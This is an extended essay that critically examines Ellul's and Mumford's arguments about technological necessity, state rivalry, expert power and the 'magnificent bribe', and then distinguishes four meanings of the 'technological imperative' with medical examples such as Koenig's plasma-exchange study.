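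In the same foreword, Ellul writes that people today are not more determined than their ancestors, only determined differently. He thinks people have to keep winning their freedom, and that the first free act is to recognize the necessity that presses on them. Lipps emphasizes that Ellul presents himself as a physician whose job is to diagnose, but still urges readers to resist in their work, families and religious life.

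This answer doesn't fit the comparison with 3 and 4, because becoming aware that 4 is greater than 3 doesn't allow anyone to change it. If awareness can help people choose another method, then the necessity is conditional, and people choose the most efficient method only as long as they accept efficiency as the sole reason for choosing. This conditional argument is much better than the one Ellul states, and his foreword requires it.

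In 1965 Ellul told the economist Robert Theobald, who had reviewed the book, that he had never meant to describe an inevitable doom, only one that was becoming more and more probable. He said intellectuals, technicians and politicians were too deeply involved to prevent it, and philosophers and artists didn't count because they were not technical. He thought only a psychological and spiritual revolution in a large group of people could prevent it, and he saw no sign that one had begun. Theobald replied that Ellul seemed to deny people any influence over technique and then to promise them a path to freedom.

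Ellul's theology explains part of this. The New Atlantis reports that he wrote his sociological and theological books as opposing halves of one argument, with works such as *The Ethics of Freedom* answering *The Technological Society*, and later complained that nobody read them together. In his view, a system that takes in every human activity can meet real opposition only from something outside it, which for him meant the God of the Bible. A reader who doesn't share his faith can accept the diagnosis but lacks his source of hope. Such a reader can also doubt that the system takes in everything, in which case opposition need not come from outside the world.

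Other interpreters defend Ellul by reading his most extreme sentences as deliberate exaggeration. Katherine Temple argued in 1980 that he described a completely machine-like society to show where the present direction would lead if people did nothing to change it. This charitable reading is probably right about some passages, but as The New Atlantis concedes, it is often unclear whether Ellul is reporting facts or extrapolating from a tendency. If he exaggerated as a warning, those sentences aren't evidence that managers and officials have already lost the power to choose.

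Coccimiglio gives more attention to Ellul's call for an ethics of nonpower, which she would extend to politics and to scientific research, where researchers would look for the point at which a tool becomes harmful. She also reports his view that people are not very passionate about freedom, and that their needs for safety, conformity and saving effort go deeper. If that is right, people can turn down the most efficient method but seldom want to. This claim is more modest than automatism and fits the evidence better.

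## Ellul on the state and national rivalry as enforcers of technique

On pages 82 to 85 of *The Technological Society*, Ellul turns from the choice between technical methods to people who would rather keep working by custom, conscience or personal knack than adopt the most efficient method. He thinks that whoever brings a technique into their field will drive them out or force them to copy it, even if nobody intends this. For example, a craftsman can lose his customers to a factory owner who has never heard of him.

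Ellul argues that a person or country has two choices. It can keep its freedom of choice and rely on traditional, moral or personal means, but it will then lose to a power it cannot resist. Or it can accept technical necessity and win, but it will then be permanently a slave to technique. Freedom disappears either way, so he calls technique "a matter of life or death for individuals and groups alike".

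This argument assumes that people who use a technique defeat those who don't, that the defeated lose the freedom they were trying to keep by refusing it, and that they would also lose that freedom by adopting it.

The history of weaving supports the first premise. In the 1820s about 240,000 people in Britain wove cotton on handlooms, and by the early 1860s only a few thousand still did. But it also shows that Ellul was too optimistic about the other option, accepting technical necessity. A handloom weaver could not win that way, because he couldn't afford a mill. If he gave up his loom, he could at best look for a job in one, but mill owners mostly hired women and children to mind the power looms.

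How much people lose by refusing a technology depends on what their rivals can take from them. An invading army can take everything. If half a village choir stays home to listen to the radio, the others can still sing, though less well. Ellul describes both kinds of case in the same words, so refusal in the second seems to carry the danger it has in the first.

The third premise depends on Ellul's monism, the claim that nobody can take some techniques and leave the rest. If that claim were false, a country could adopt the one technique it needed for its defence and still choose freely about the others.

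Ellul's own example of the dilemma is propaganda. He relies on Sergei Chakhotin, a Russian biologist who in 1932 helped run the campaign of the Iron Front, an alliance of German Social Democrats and trade unions, against the Nazis. Chakhotin gave the Front a symbol of three arrows, and parades and slogans to match Hitler's. Ellul concludes that only propaganda can counter propaganda, and that appeals to religion, culture or education are useless.

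The German elections of that year don't support this. The political scientist Jürgen Falter estimated that Protestants were about twice as likely as Catholics to vote for the Nazis. Catholics had their own party, newspapers and clubs, which Ellul might count as techniques, but they also had bishops who told them that Nazism was incompatible with their faith. The Iron Front adopted the Nazis' methods, but Hitler still became chancellor in January 1933.

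### Napoleon's rivals and imitators

In his history of the Industrial Revolution (pp. 54–60), Ellul gives the state a large part in the rise of technique. He thinks the French Revolution and Napoleon brought technical methods into administration, law and war, and that competition with Napoleon then led the British government to do the same.

In 1794 the French opened a line of towers between Paris and Lille, on which operators passed messages by moving wooden arms. Britain, then at war with France, copied the idea, and by 1796 the Admiralty had its own line of signal stations from London to the Kent coast, with shutters instead of arms. The war also led the British government to pay for one of the earliest cases of mass production with machine tools. The Royal Navy needed about 100,000 wooden pulley blocks a year, and in the early 1800s it installed machines at Portsmouth, designed by the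 French-born engineer Marc Brunel, with which ten unskilled men could do the work of 110 skilled ones.

The income tax is a more revealing case, and Ellul counts public finance among the oldest techniques of the state. William Pitt, the prime minister, introduced the tax in 1799 to pay for the war with France. In 1816, after Napoleon's defeat, Parliament abolished it against the government's wishes and ordered officials to destroy the records. So people were able to give up the technique when the rivalry ended. But Robert Peel brought it back in 1842 to close a peacetime deficit, and British governments have collected it ever since. The war therefore doesn't explain why Britain still has an income tax.

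In his pages on universalism (116 to 133), Ellul describes how techniques spread from the West to the rest of the world, first through trade and war and then through imitation. In his account, defeated peoples want the means that defeated them, and technicians travel abroad to teach them. He thinks techniques also break up the families, villages and religious customs that had held these societies together.

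Japan is a good example of imitation under threat. After American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s, its leaders feared that they would share China's fate, and from 1868 a new government set out to acquire Western arms and industry. It modelled its navy on Britain's. It first hired French instructors for its army, but switched to the German model in the years after Prussia defeated France in 1871. This fits Ellul's view that rivals copy whoever wins. Yet the same government rejected other Western practices and built up the worship of the emperor. The foreign threat forced Japan to build a modern army, but its leaders still had considerable choice about what kind of country the army would serve.

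### The politician and the expert

Ellul thinks the state enforces technique on its own citizens as well as against other states, so it matters to him who makes its decisions. In the part of the book about the conflict between politicians and technicians (pages 258 to 267), he says that although experts formally advise and ministers decide, only one reasonable solution usually remains once the experts have done their work properly. The minister is free to try another at his own risk, since everyone will know he ignored the advice if it fails. Helmut Schelsky described politics similarly a few years later.

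One of Ellul's examples is President Truman's removal of General Douglas MacArthur from command of the United Nations forces in the Korean War in April 1951. Ellul repeats, with explicit reservations, a story that an early computer at the US National Bureau of Standards made the decision after solving equations that represented the military and economic consequences of MacArthur's plan to widen the war.

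Ellul was right to have reservations about the story. MacArthur had been publicly attacking the president's policy of confining the war to Korea. On 5 April the Republican leader in the House of Representatives read out a letter in which the general repeated the criticism. Truman relieved him six days later, after consulting his senior advisers and hearing that the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. Truman could not have calculated how much defiance a president should tolerate. The Bureau did have such a computer, which ran planning calculations for the Air Force. Ellul's more careful point, that politicians have less left to decide as governments get better at this kind of work, doesn't depend on the story.

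Truman's decision about the hydrogen bomb shows more clearly how a president can feel that he has no choice. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October the US Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee of scientists and engineers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. In January 1950 three senior officials met with Truman for about seven minutes and recommended going ahead. According to people who were there, he asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and answered that in that case the United States had no choice.

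Here Truman went against his most eminent experts because he feared a rival. Experts and rivals can push in opposite directions, as they did in this case, though Ellul treats them as parts of one pressure. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If Sakharov was right, Truman's reasoning was sound, and his decision was about as close as a real one comes to Ellul's dilemma.

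Ellul went further in *The Political Illusion* (1965), arguing that voters can't recover the choice that ministers had lost. He argues that governments decide freely only about passing matters, while necessity settles the lasting ones. In his view, citizens can't control the state by voting, because the offices that prepare and carry out decisions stay in place whoever wins the election. EBSCO's short introduction, *The Technological Society by Jacques Ellul*, groups the book with *The Technological Society* and *Propaganda* as a trilogy.

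The French atomic bomb fits this description rather well. When Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered preparations in April 1958 for a test in early 1960, much of the work was already finished. Charles de Gaulle, who usually gets the credit for the bomb, did not return to power until that June. The American political scientist Lawrence Scheinman showed in 1965 that a small group of officials, officers and sympathetic politicians had been moving the project along for years while successive governments avoided an open decision.

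But politicians had also chosen the officials. The first scientific head of the French atomic energy commission, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist who said he would not work on weapons for use against the Soviet Union, and the government dismissed him in 1950. Experts may well present a minister with a single reasonable option if earlier ministers have removed the experts who would have presented another.

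In *The Technological System*, Ellul answered a related objection from Michel Rocard, a French socialist who later became prime minister. Rocard had argued in 1970 that the important question about research was whether economic growth served everyone or only the profits of a few, and that capitalism prevented France from making full use of its discoveries. Ellul replied that Rocard was confusing technology with the use that capitalists and de Gaulle's governments made of it, and that he couldn't explain why the same economic system worked rather well in Japan and West Germany.

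This is a fair reply to Rocard, but the comparison is also evidence against Ellul. Japan and West Germany spent little of their research money on arms and a great deal on cars, chemicals and electronics, while France spent heavily on nuclear weapons and military aircraft. The three countries had similar economies and experts. Their spending differed because Japan and West Germany had lost a war and accepted limits on their armaments, and because French governments wanted an independent deterrent.

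### When the state owns the technique

In the nineteenth century, private owners controlled most new techniques, and the state could restrain them. Parliament limited working hours in British factories and made railway companies fit better brakes. Ellul thinks this check disappears as the state takes over techniques, which it does partly because many have become too expensive or too important for private owners. The officials who would once have restrained a railway company now run the railway and answer for its results, so they judge it as its managers do, and no one outside has comparable power to restrain it.

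American nuclear policy gives Ellul some support. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission built the country's nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it both promoted nuclear power and licensed the reactors. Critics complained that it went easy on an industry it was trying to create. But Congress was able to act on this conflict of interest, and in 1974 it abolished the commission and gave the licensing to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

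A state is also made up of many offices that often obstruct one another. In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, had nearly finished the Tellico Dam when biologists found a small endangered fish, the snail darter, in the river. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the dam under the Endangered Species Act. Congress set up a committee of senior officials who could grant exemptions. In January 1979 they unanimously refused one for Tellico, largely because their economists had calculated that the dam wasn't worth even the cost of finishing it. That autumn the dam's supporters in Congress attached an exemption to a spending bill, and the Authority closed the gates in November.

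Ellul's explanation is wrong at each stage of this case, though he could claim the completed dam as a victory for technique. One part of the state stopped a dam that another part owned, the experts advised against completing it, and the politicians overruled them to bring a project to Tennessee.

### Hitler and the corrupt politician

Ellul admits exceptions of this kind. Hitler often overruled his experts, and corrupt politicians slow the technicians down because a minister who takes bribes gives the contract to whoever pays him rather than to the firm with the best design. Corruption thus leaves politicians a sort of freedom.

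Hitler's record doesn't fit the idea of a single reasonable solution. In early 1940 he dropped the army command's plan for attacking France in favour of one by General Erich von Manstein, who wanted to send the tanks through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, and France fell in six weeks. In November 1942 he refused to let the army encircled at Stalingrad break out, though its commanders wanted to, and lost all of it. Stalingrad fits Ellul's warning about the peril of rejecting the experts' solution. In 1940, however, the experts disagreed, which left Hitler a choice, and he picked the plan that worked. Ellul's argument holds only where experts agree, and they tend to disagree most about new and uncertain ventures such as the 1940 attack.

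Patronage can slow technicians down for a long time. Members of the US Congress dislike losing military bases in their districts, and in 1977 they passed a law that made closures so cumbersome that the Pentagon closed no major base for more than a decade. In 1988 Congress got around this obstacle by having an independent commission draw up a list of closures and agreeing to accept or reject it whole. This is a clear case of the single option that Ellul says technicians leave to politicians, but here the politicians designed the procedure and could decline to use it again. The last round was in 2005, and Congress turned down the Pentagon's later requests for another.

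These exceptions reduce Ellul's claim to one about the consequences of defying experts. Politicians who defy them risk their reputations, some waste public money, and a few lose wars. These risks are often enough to keep politicians obedient. But a minister who obeys for this reason has weighed the consequences, and another minister may weigh them differently.

### Is rivalry necessary?

Ellul's pages on rivalry can support either of two claims. One is that rivalry speeds up technique, because governments at war or in fear of it adopt methods they would otherwise have adopted later. The other is that technique dominates only because of rivalry, so people without rivals would be free to refuse it. If the second claim were true, rivals could recover their freedom by agreeing to hold back.

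In Ellul's account, the modern growth of technique didn't need rivalry between states to begin. He lists five conditions that came together in the eighteenth century to start it: a long period of technical preparation, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society loose enough to be reshaped, and a clear intention to pursue technical progress. Rivalry isn't among them, although it could strengthen the last. He also argues that people choose the better method just as they judge 4 to be greater than 3, which doesn't require a rival either. Only his argument that those who refuse a technique will be defeated requires a rival, since something has to defeat them.

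Ellul's account of the cinema in *The Technological Society* shows how technique could spread without any threat. He describes a man who comes home from monotonous work, can't bear to think about his life, and goes to see a film in which he imagines himself getting the girl and killing the villain. Ellul distinguishes this from propaganda, which an organizer plans, and says that amusement meets a need of the crowd. Film companies compete with one another, but a man who stays at home doesn't fall behind a rival. Ellul considers the moviegoer dependent even though he goes because he wants to.

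In the book's last chapter Ellul discusses predictions for the year 2000 that American and Russian scientists had made in the French weekly *L'Express* in 1960. The scientists expected people to live in artificial satellites, eat only synthetic food and travel routinely to the Moon. Ellul treats the predictions as a single vision, which implies that both sides of the Cold War were heading toward the same future and that it would make little difference which reached it first.

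The Moon landings are the best evidence against Ellul here. President Kennedy told the head of NASA, the American space agency, in 1962 that he wasn't that interested in space and that the point was to beat the Russians. NASA's share of federal spending rose above 4 percent in the mid-1960s and fell to about 1 percent by 1975. Twelve Americans walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, which showed that it could be done, but nobody landed there in the next fifty years. The landings depended on rivalry, and Congress stopped paying for them once the United States had won the race. Weather and communications satellites, which came out of the same race, kept multiplying because people wanted forecasts and telephone calls.

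## Mumford on authoritarian technics and the rewards of compliance

Mumford compared the builders of space rockets to the builders of the pyramids during the race to the Moon. If the comparison is right, rivalry with the Russians gave the American government an occasion to do what rulers had wanted to do for five thousand years. He also thought that ordinary people went along with it because they benefited a good deal, and that they could stop complying.

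In his 1964 essay, Mumford argued that two kinds of technics have existed side by side since late Neolithic times in the Near East. Democratic technics is small-scale production that rests mainly on human skill and animal energy. It may use machines, provided the craftsman or farmer directs the work. Mumford calls it man-centred and relatively weak, but resourceful and durable, and his examples include the textiles of Damascus and the pottery of fifth-century Athens. In authoritarian technics, a central power organizes thousands of people for purposes that reach beyond their villages. He calls it system-centred and immensely powerful, but inherently unstable. In his account, it began with the kings of the fourth millennium BC, whose subjects dug canals, raised huge crops and built monuments.

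Athens is a less clear example than Mumford suggests. Slaves worked in some of its potteries, and thousands more mined the silver at Laurion that helped pay for the Athenian navy.

Mumford considers democratic technics durable because villages, which needed little from their surroundings and existed everywhere, could recover from disasters that ruined a capital. The early kingdoms fell apart when messages failed to arrive or a link in the chain of command broke. Rulers also had little control over farming, which took about nine-tenths of all labour. Even the Romans, once they had broken resistance and collected taxes, left conquered peoples a good deal of self-government. But democratic technics has survived competition badly, as Britain's handloom weavers found, and Mumford warns that what remains of it may soon disappear too.

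### A bicycle and an electricity grid

Mumford's definition of democratic technics concerns how people make things, so the bicycle fits it less well than the rider's independence suggests. A cyclist supplies the power, chooses the route and can usually mend a puncture at the roadside, but bicycle makers in the 1890s needed steel tubes, standardized parts and a great deal of rubber. Some of the rubber came from the Congo, where the agents of King Leopold II of Belgium used coercion as brutal as any in Mumford's history, taking hostages and killing villagers to force others to collect it.

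The electricity grid looks authoritarian in its operation, but its ownership and use can be democratic. Engineers in control rooms have to match supply to demand from second to second, and no household can choose its own frequency. On 9 November 1965, a relay set too low at a power station near Niagara Falls started a chain of failures that left about 30 million people in Canada and the United States without power. The blackout closely fits Mumford's description of a strong but unstable system. But many American farmers first got electricity in the 1930s and 1940s through cooperatives that they owned, with one vote per member. A carpenter also directs his own work as fully with an electric saw as with a handsaw.

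Mumford's distinction between authoritarian and democratic technics describes relationships between people better than it describes objects. Different people may direct a technology's makers, run it and decide how to use it. Farmers can vote on who manages their electric cooperative and what it charges, for example, but somebody still has to keep the supply of electricity matched to demand.

### A machine made of people

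Mumford later called authoritarian technics the megamachine, a large, centrally commanded organization in which people serve as the parts. In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, Mumford (1967) explains how kings first built one. Officials stored surplus grain in guarded granaries, and whoever handed out the grain could control the people who needed it. Writing let officials keep accounts and check whether subordinates had carried out orders. Force alone was not enough, so armed chieftains allied themselves with priests, who declared the king divine and disobedience a sin. The king could then set thousands of people to narrow, repetitive tasks under one command.

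Archaeologists have since found some support for this. In 2013 a French-led team working on Egypt's Red Sea coast found the daily logbook of an official named Merer, whose crew shipped limestone for the Great Pyramid. But excavators at Giza have also found bakeries, the bones of large numbers of cattle and workmen's tombs near the pyramids, and one of the gangs called itself the "Friends of Khufu", after its king. Some of the builders evidently ate well and took pride in the job. Mumford had allowed for the pride, writing that even the lowliest worker shared in the glory of these works. But he treated reward as chiefly a modern substitute for punishment, and the cattle bones suggest that the pharaohs already used both reward and punishment.

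Mumford (1970) argued in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)* that the modern megamachine took shape as states inherited the claims of kings and brought back compulsory military service. In his account, it reached its full form in the atomic bomb project, with the president as king and a secret circle of scientists as the priesthood. By his figures, the United States spent $35 billion on atomic energy in twenty years and more than $50 billion a year on the Cold War. He counted reactors, motorways and rockets among the new pyramids, and compared nuclear shelters to the tombs inside the old ones.

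Mumford thought automation had removed the old system's worst weakness, its dependence on people who might disobey. The computer worried him most. Loeb recounts in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail* that Mumford imagined a central computer replacing the king, with a record of every action and conversation.

The American socialist Michael Harrington reviewed the first volume in *Partisan Review* in 1968 and wrote that the theory of the megamachine "either asserts too little or too much". If Mumford meant only that large undertakings need a division of labour and a chain of command, historians already knew it. If he meant that Pharaoh and President Johnson had the same technology because both needed complex organization, he was stretching the evidence. Rocket building, unlike pyramid building, gave the government an excuse to subsidize a revolutionary technology, and Harrington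 thought this difference mattered far more than any likeness between the two.

Harrington is right about the consequences. The space race left people with useful satellites, whereas a finished pyramid did little for the Egyptians who had built it. The workers' situations also differed, since the roughly 400,000 people who worked on the Apollo programme at its height drew wages and could resign. Mumford's best defence is that he was comparing forms of command, and that he himself identified automation, nuclear energy and reward as what was new in the modern form. The New York Review of Books gave the second volume a similarly mixed review, which noted its ponderous slogans but found the argument elaborate and often sensible. Harrington accepted, as many socialists did not, that a new government that took over the factories and kept their way of organizing work would also keep the inhuman values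 built into it.

### The magnificent bribe

Mumford thought people in democracies had given in so easily because modern industry had kept one democratic promise, that every member of society should have a share in the goods. Ordinary people could now have food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that few of the rich had enjoyed before. He called this a "magnificent bribe". Mumford did not think the goods were worthless. In *The Magnificent Bribe*, an essay for general readers in Real Life, Loeb notes that Mumford rode in cars, talked to friends on the telephone and warned against rejecting such things out of hand.

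In return for the bribe, people must ask for nothing that the system doesn't provide and accept everything it does provide, processed and packaged, in the quantities that suit the system. Once they agree to this, Mumford says, "no further choice remains".

Taken literally, this is false. Several million American households had no television in 1964, and nobody punished them for it. A bribe also needs somebody to offer it, and in Mumford's account no one is in charge. Even the managers and scientists are caught in the organization they have built. A firm that makes refrigerators is trying to sell them, and it asks its customers only for money.

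The condition makes more sense as a description of the combined effect of many separate purchases. As customers bought refrigerators, ice companies stopped delivering, much as buses lost passengers to the car. A family happy with its icebox then had to buy a refrigerator too, though no one had ever presented the choice to them as a bargain.

Loeb applies the idea to smartphones, online shopping and social media. He thinks the bribe explains why people join, but that what he calls "megatechnic blackmail" keeps them there once they have seen the drawbacks. People who joined Facebook for its benefits now stay because leaving would cut them off from friends and news. A new smartphone that starts as a luxury becomes hard to do without.

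The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues tested something close to this in 2023 with about a thousand American college students and real money. The average TikTok user wanted $59 to give up the account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. But the same users would on average have paid $28 to have all the students at their university, themselves included, leave for that time. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. A bribe alone can't explain this, since people don't pay to have a benefit taken away. Many of these students were using the service because the others were, and would have been glad to give it up if the others did too.

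Loeb goes beyond this evidence. He doubts that Mumford would have accepted personal computers as tools of independence, and suspects he would have seen them as another bribe. Loeb may be right about Mumford, but the bicycle problem applies here too. A novelist who types on a computer with no internet connection directs her own work, although she could not have made the machine.

### Power, myth and rivalry

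Mumford explains people's attachment to technology differently from Ellul. In Mumford's account, those at the top want power and are never satisfied with what they have. Nearly everyone believes what he calls the myth of the machine, the idea that the megamachine is by nature irresistible and benefits anyone who doesn't oppose it. The goods the system supplies make this belief easy to hold.

Ellul thought that competition forces unwilling people to adopt techniques. Mumford, by contrast, called the Cold War an "essential device for expanding the megamachine" and wrote that a constant threat of war is the surest way to hold its parts together. On this view, governments need their enemies, and a threat does help a ministry to get its budget. But American military spending fell from about 6 percent of national income in the mid-1980s to about 3 percent by 2000, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.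 If an insatiable appetite for power had been the main cause of this spending, officials should have found a way to keep it up. The fall fits Ellul's explanation better, as does Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, if the Soviet Union was going to build one whatever he did.

Winner classes Mumford among writers who blame technology's excesses on a flaw in human character, and quotes him attributing the loss of craft traditions to "cupidity, power-hunger, overweening pride, and indifference to the future". Winner is sceptical of such explanations. He argues that many peoples have lived without any urge toward unlimited technology, and that most engineers spend their days on narrow, dull problems, so it is unfair to assume that a wish to dominate drives them. Farmers and builders had also stripped northern China of its forests by the thirteenth century, so the damage is not peculiar to the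 modern West.

Swer (2004) gives a partial answer in *Technics and (para)praxis*, a study of Mumford's debt to Freud. Swer explains that for Mumford the will to power drives both kinds of technics and does good as long as the desire to live and to grow keeps it in check. A shared picture of the world maintains or upsets this balance, and since the seventeenth century a mechanical picture has upset it. On this reading, Mumford does not blame human nature as such, and Winner too concedes that he did not reduce people to the will to power. The reading leaves open how a world picture found in Francis Bacon's books comes to shape what engineers design. An engineer who straightens a river to stop it flooding a town has a practical reason that doesn't depend on a myth.

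### Whether people can still refuse

Swer reads Mumford as a voluntarist, someone who sees human choice as the source of technical change. In a 1944 book Mumford wrote that "nothing that man has created is outside his capacity to change". He had been even more hopeful in *Technics and Civilization* (1934), where he supposed that people who had seen the First World War would learn to fit machines to human needs, and that a mature society would want fewer of them. By 1959 he was calling the 1934 book "something of a museum piece", and he admitted he had been wrong to think people were losing their faith in the machine.

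On page 88 of *The Technological Society*, Ellul objected to Mumford's earlier view that mechanical progress would slow down. Some machines do reach a limit. The best water turbines of the 1930s already turned about nine-tenths of the energy of falling water into work, so nobody could ever double their efficiency. But Ellul counted administration, propaganda and teaching methods as technique, so a slowdown in machines would not have troubled him. The arrival of computers within a few years of Mumford's forecast also supported Ellul's view. By 1964 Mumford agreed that technical power tends to increase without limit, though he still thought people could limit it by asking less of their machines.

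Mumford called his dark picture "a warning against what may happen" and denied that it was a prediction. His remedy in 1964 was to cut the system back until it left room for human alternatives, and to accept fewer goods in return. In 1970 he also recommended "quiet acts of mental and physical withdrawal". The historian Rosalind Williams found this naive, because the systems built on the myths are real even though the myths may be empty. Swer replies that withdrawal was meant only as a beginning, and that an oppressive system loses its power once people stop consenting to run it.

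Eastern Europe offers some evidence for each of them. Many citizens of the communist states had stopped believing in official doctrine long before 1989, yet they kept going to work and marching in parades, and the governments survived. Those governments fell within months once large crowds refused to comply together and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

Mumford's own history raises a harder difficulty. He says automation has freed the megamachine from its dependence on people who might disobey. If so, withdrawing one's labour achieves less than it would have under the pharaohs. He seems not to have noticed the conflict. His favourite story, however, suggests that the system still depends on people. In 1962 the automatic controls of John Glenn's space capsule malfunctioned, and the astronaut had to steer it himself. The system also still needs taxpayers and customers.

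Mumford thought childbirth in the early 1960s was already moving from an "often lethal" hospital routine to one that gave the mother back some initiative. He was unfair to the hospitals, since American maternal deaths had fallen by more than 90 percent since the mid-1930s, while most births were moving into them. But he was right that mothers would change the routine. In the following decades many refused heavy sedation and brought their husbands into the delivery room. Nearly all mothers still gave birth in hospital, however, and the share of births by caesarean section rose from about 5 percent in 1970 to about a third. Mothers who accepted the hospital could still change some of its practices, which is more choice than Mumford's bribe was supposed to leave them.

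Mumford also took part in a refusal. In the 1950s Robert Moses, who ran New York's parks and much of its road building, wanted to put a road through Washington Square in Manhattan. Neighbourhood mothers organized against it, and Mumford publicly backed them. The city closed the park to cars in 1958, at first as a trial, and it has stayed closed. The closure gave no rival city an advantage, and residents could still drive elsewhere.

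## The technological imperative and its different meanings

People use the phrase "technological imperative" for at least four different claims, and evidence against one of them may not affect the others.

The normative claim is that people ought to do whatever technology enables them to do. A doctor accepts it if she puts a dying patient on a ventilator only because the ward has one free. Observation cannot refute a claim about duty, but it can show whether people believe it. Many evidently do not, since many countries outlawed human cloning after Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, although biologists thought cloning humans might soon be possible.

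The functional claim is that a technology works only if its users supply certain conditions, so adopting it commits them to more than the device. Airlines that bought jets, for example, needed airports with longer runways. Winner developed this claim more fully than anyone else. A case in which users got the benefit without the supposed condition would count against it. Millions of Africans, for instance, acquired telephones without the copper wires that telephone service had previously needed.

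The competitive claim is that rivals who adopt a technology will outcompete anyone who refuses it, as mill owners outcompeted the handloom weavers. A community that refused a technology and still competed successfully with such rivals for decades would be evidence against this claim. The organizational claim is that a firm's production technology determines how its managers must organize it. A steelworks, for example, has to run in shifts because its furnaces can't cool overnight. Researchers could refute this claim by finding equally successful firms that use the same machines but are organized differently.

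Someone could believe the functional, competitive and organizational claims and regret that they are true. The normative claim is odder because it makes going along with technology a duty, and hardly anyone has openly defended it.

### Why "can" does not imply "ought"

Hasan Ozbekhan, a Turkish-born planner, gave the normative claim its best-known wording, "'Can' Implies 'Ought'", in the subtitle of his 1967 paper *The triumph of technology*. He wrote the paper at the System Development Corporation, a Californian firm that had programmed the computers of the American air defence system. The subtitle reverses a principle usually credited to Immanuel Kant, that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

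Ozbekhan meant the subtitle of *The Triumph of Technology*, "'Can' Implies 'Ought'", as a complaint. He thought that people who saw technology as triumphant had come to treat whatever was feasible as a goal. He proposed that planners first agree on their norms and then judge feasibility by those norms. He expected this to free policy making from what he called its prison of "expediency".

The principle that "can" implies "ought" fails logically, because anyone who can do something can usually also leave it undone. A surgeon able to remove a healthy appendix would have a duty to remove it and a duty to leave it in, and she can't do both. Limiting the principle to new and impressive things doesn't solve the problem. A hospital may have enough money for a new scanner or a new operating theatre but not for both, and knowing that each is possible doesn't help anyone decide which matters more.

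According to Lübbe's *Technokratie* (1998), the German physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker objected that doing everything technically possible is "untechnical behaviour" (*ein untechnisches Verhalten*). The remark makes sense if a technique is a means to some purpose. A driver who keeps the pedal on the floor because the car can do 200 kilometres an hour is driving badly. Ellul could have agreed, since he claimed that people choose the most efficient method for a job, which is different from doing every job they can.

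The philosopher Lübbe finds the warning that we should not do everything we can do undeniable but banal. It probably is banal as a principle, but skilled people still ignore it. In *The Technological Imperative in Medical Practice*, Koenig (1988) describes a case from her earlier career as a children's nurse. Her hospital acquired a machine for peritoneal dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure in which fluid passed through the abdomen draws off waste. Nurses could do this by hand, simply and fairly safely. The machine was built for adults. It malfunctioned on a three-year-old, who nearly died from excess fluid, but the doctors kept using it.

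### What turns a possibility into pressure

People often credit Dennis Gabor, the Hungarian-British physicist who invented holography, with the rule that what can be made will be made. This is a forecast, not a claim about what people ought to do. It fits badly with Gabor's own writing. TechRadar's *The best way to predict the future is to invent it* quotes him as writing that nobody can predict the future but people can invent futures, "for good or for evil". The forecast also has clear exceptions. American firms could have built a supersonic airliner, as the British and French did, but Congress stopped funding the project in 1971.

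J. Robert Oppenheimer gave a more useful account in 1954, at the hearing that cost him his security clearance. He was explaining why he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but not in 1951. He said the 1949 plan was a tortured thing that made little technical sense, whereas the 1951 design was so "technically sweet" that nobody could argue about it. He testified that people who see something like that go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

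Oppenheimer was describing curiosity and professional pleasure, which explain why physicists were glad to work on the hydrogen bomb but not why the United States decided to build it. Truman decided that the country ought to have the weapon and ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, about a year before Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked.

Fear of blame is another motive that can lead people from "we can" to "we should". A doctor may be sued for omitting a scan that would have found a tumour, but is seldom criticised for ordering a needless one. Bjørn Hofmann, a Norwegian philosopher of medicine, writes in *Too much technology* (2015) that people think doctors who don't order tests don't care. He adds that patients who missed out on a technology make headlines, while patients who had treatment they didn't need are happy to have been "saved".

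Having already paid for a machine is another motive for using it. Suppose a hospital buys a machine for $20,000, and each treatment then costs $400 in labour and supplies. Treating 20 patients costs $28,000 in total, or $1,400 each, while treating 200 costs $100,000, or $500 each. A manager can report that the cost per patient has fallen by nearly two-thirds, although the hospital has spent more than three times as much. An idle machine looks like waste, but the $20,000 is gone whether or not the hospital treats a 21st patient, so it is no reason to treat one.

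Payment works more directly. When Koenig was writing, American insurers paid doctors far better for procedures than for talking to patients.

The economist Victor Fuchs brought the phrase into medicine in 1968, and he explained the imperative less by financial motives than by doctors' training. According to Koenig, Fuchs thought that doctors had been "imprinted" during their training to provide the best possible care, which generally meant the newest and most technological. He worried that doctors trained this way don't compare a treatment's benefit with its cost.

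Each of these motives depends on arrangements that people can alter. Legislators can change negligence rules, insurers can change what they pay for, and medical schools can change what they teach. If the imperative came only from a technology being possible, these groups would have nothing to change.

### How a treatment became routine

Koenig wanted to know why the existence of a machine makes doctors feel obliged to use it. She thought researchers who studied established treatments had started too late, so she chose therapeutic plasma exchange, which doctors still regarded as experimental. In this treatment, a machine draws a patient's blood, spins it to separate the plasma, the liquid part, and returns the blood cells with replacement fluid. Doctors used it mainly for diseases in which the body makes antibodies against its own tissues. In myasthenia gravis, for example, these antibodies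 block signals from nerves to muscles. The exchange removes the antibodies but doesn't stop the body from making more.

Koenig studied twelve plasma exchange units, eight in the United States and four in Britain, mainly between 1979 and 1981. Over about six months of observation she watched more than 200 treatments, and she interviewed 25 doctors, 13 nurses and technicians, 20 patients and 13 employees of equipment firms. A market research firm estimated that American hospitals performed 5,000 exchanges in 1977 and 40,000 in 1980. The American Blood Commission counted only about 21,000 for 1980, though Koenig thinks that figure is too low. Doctors had tried the treatment on some forty conditions, mostly before anyone had established how well it worked.

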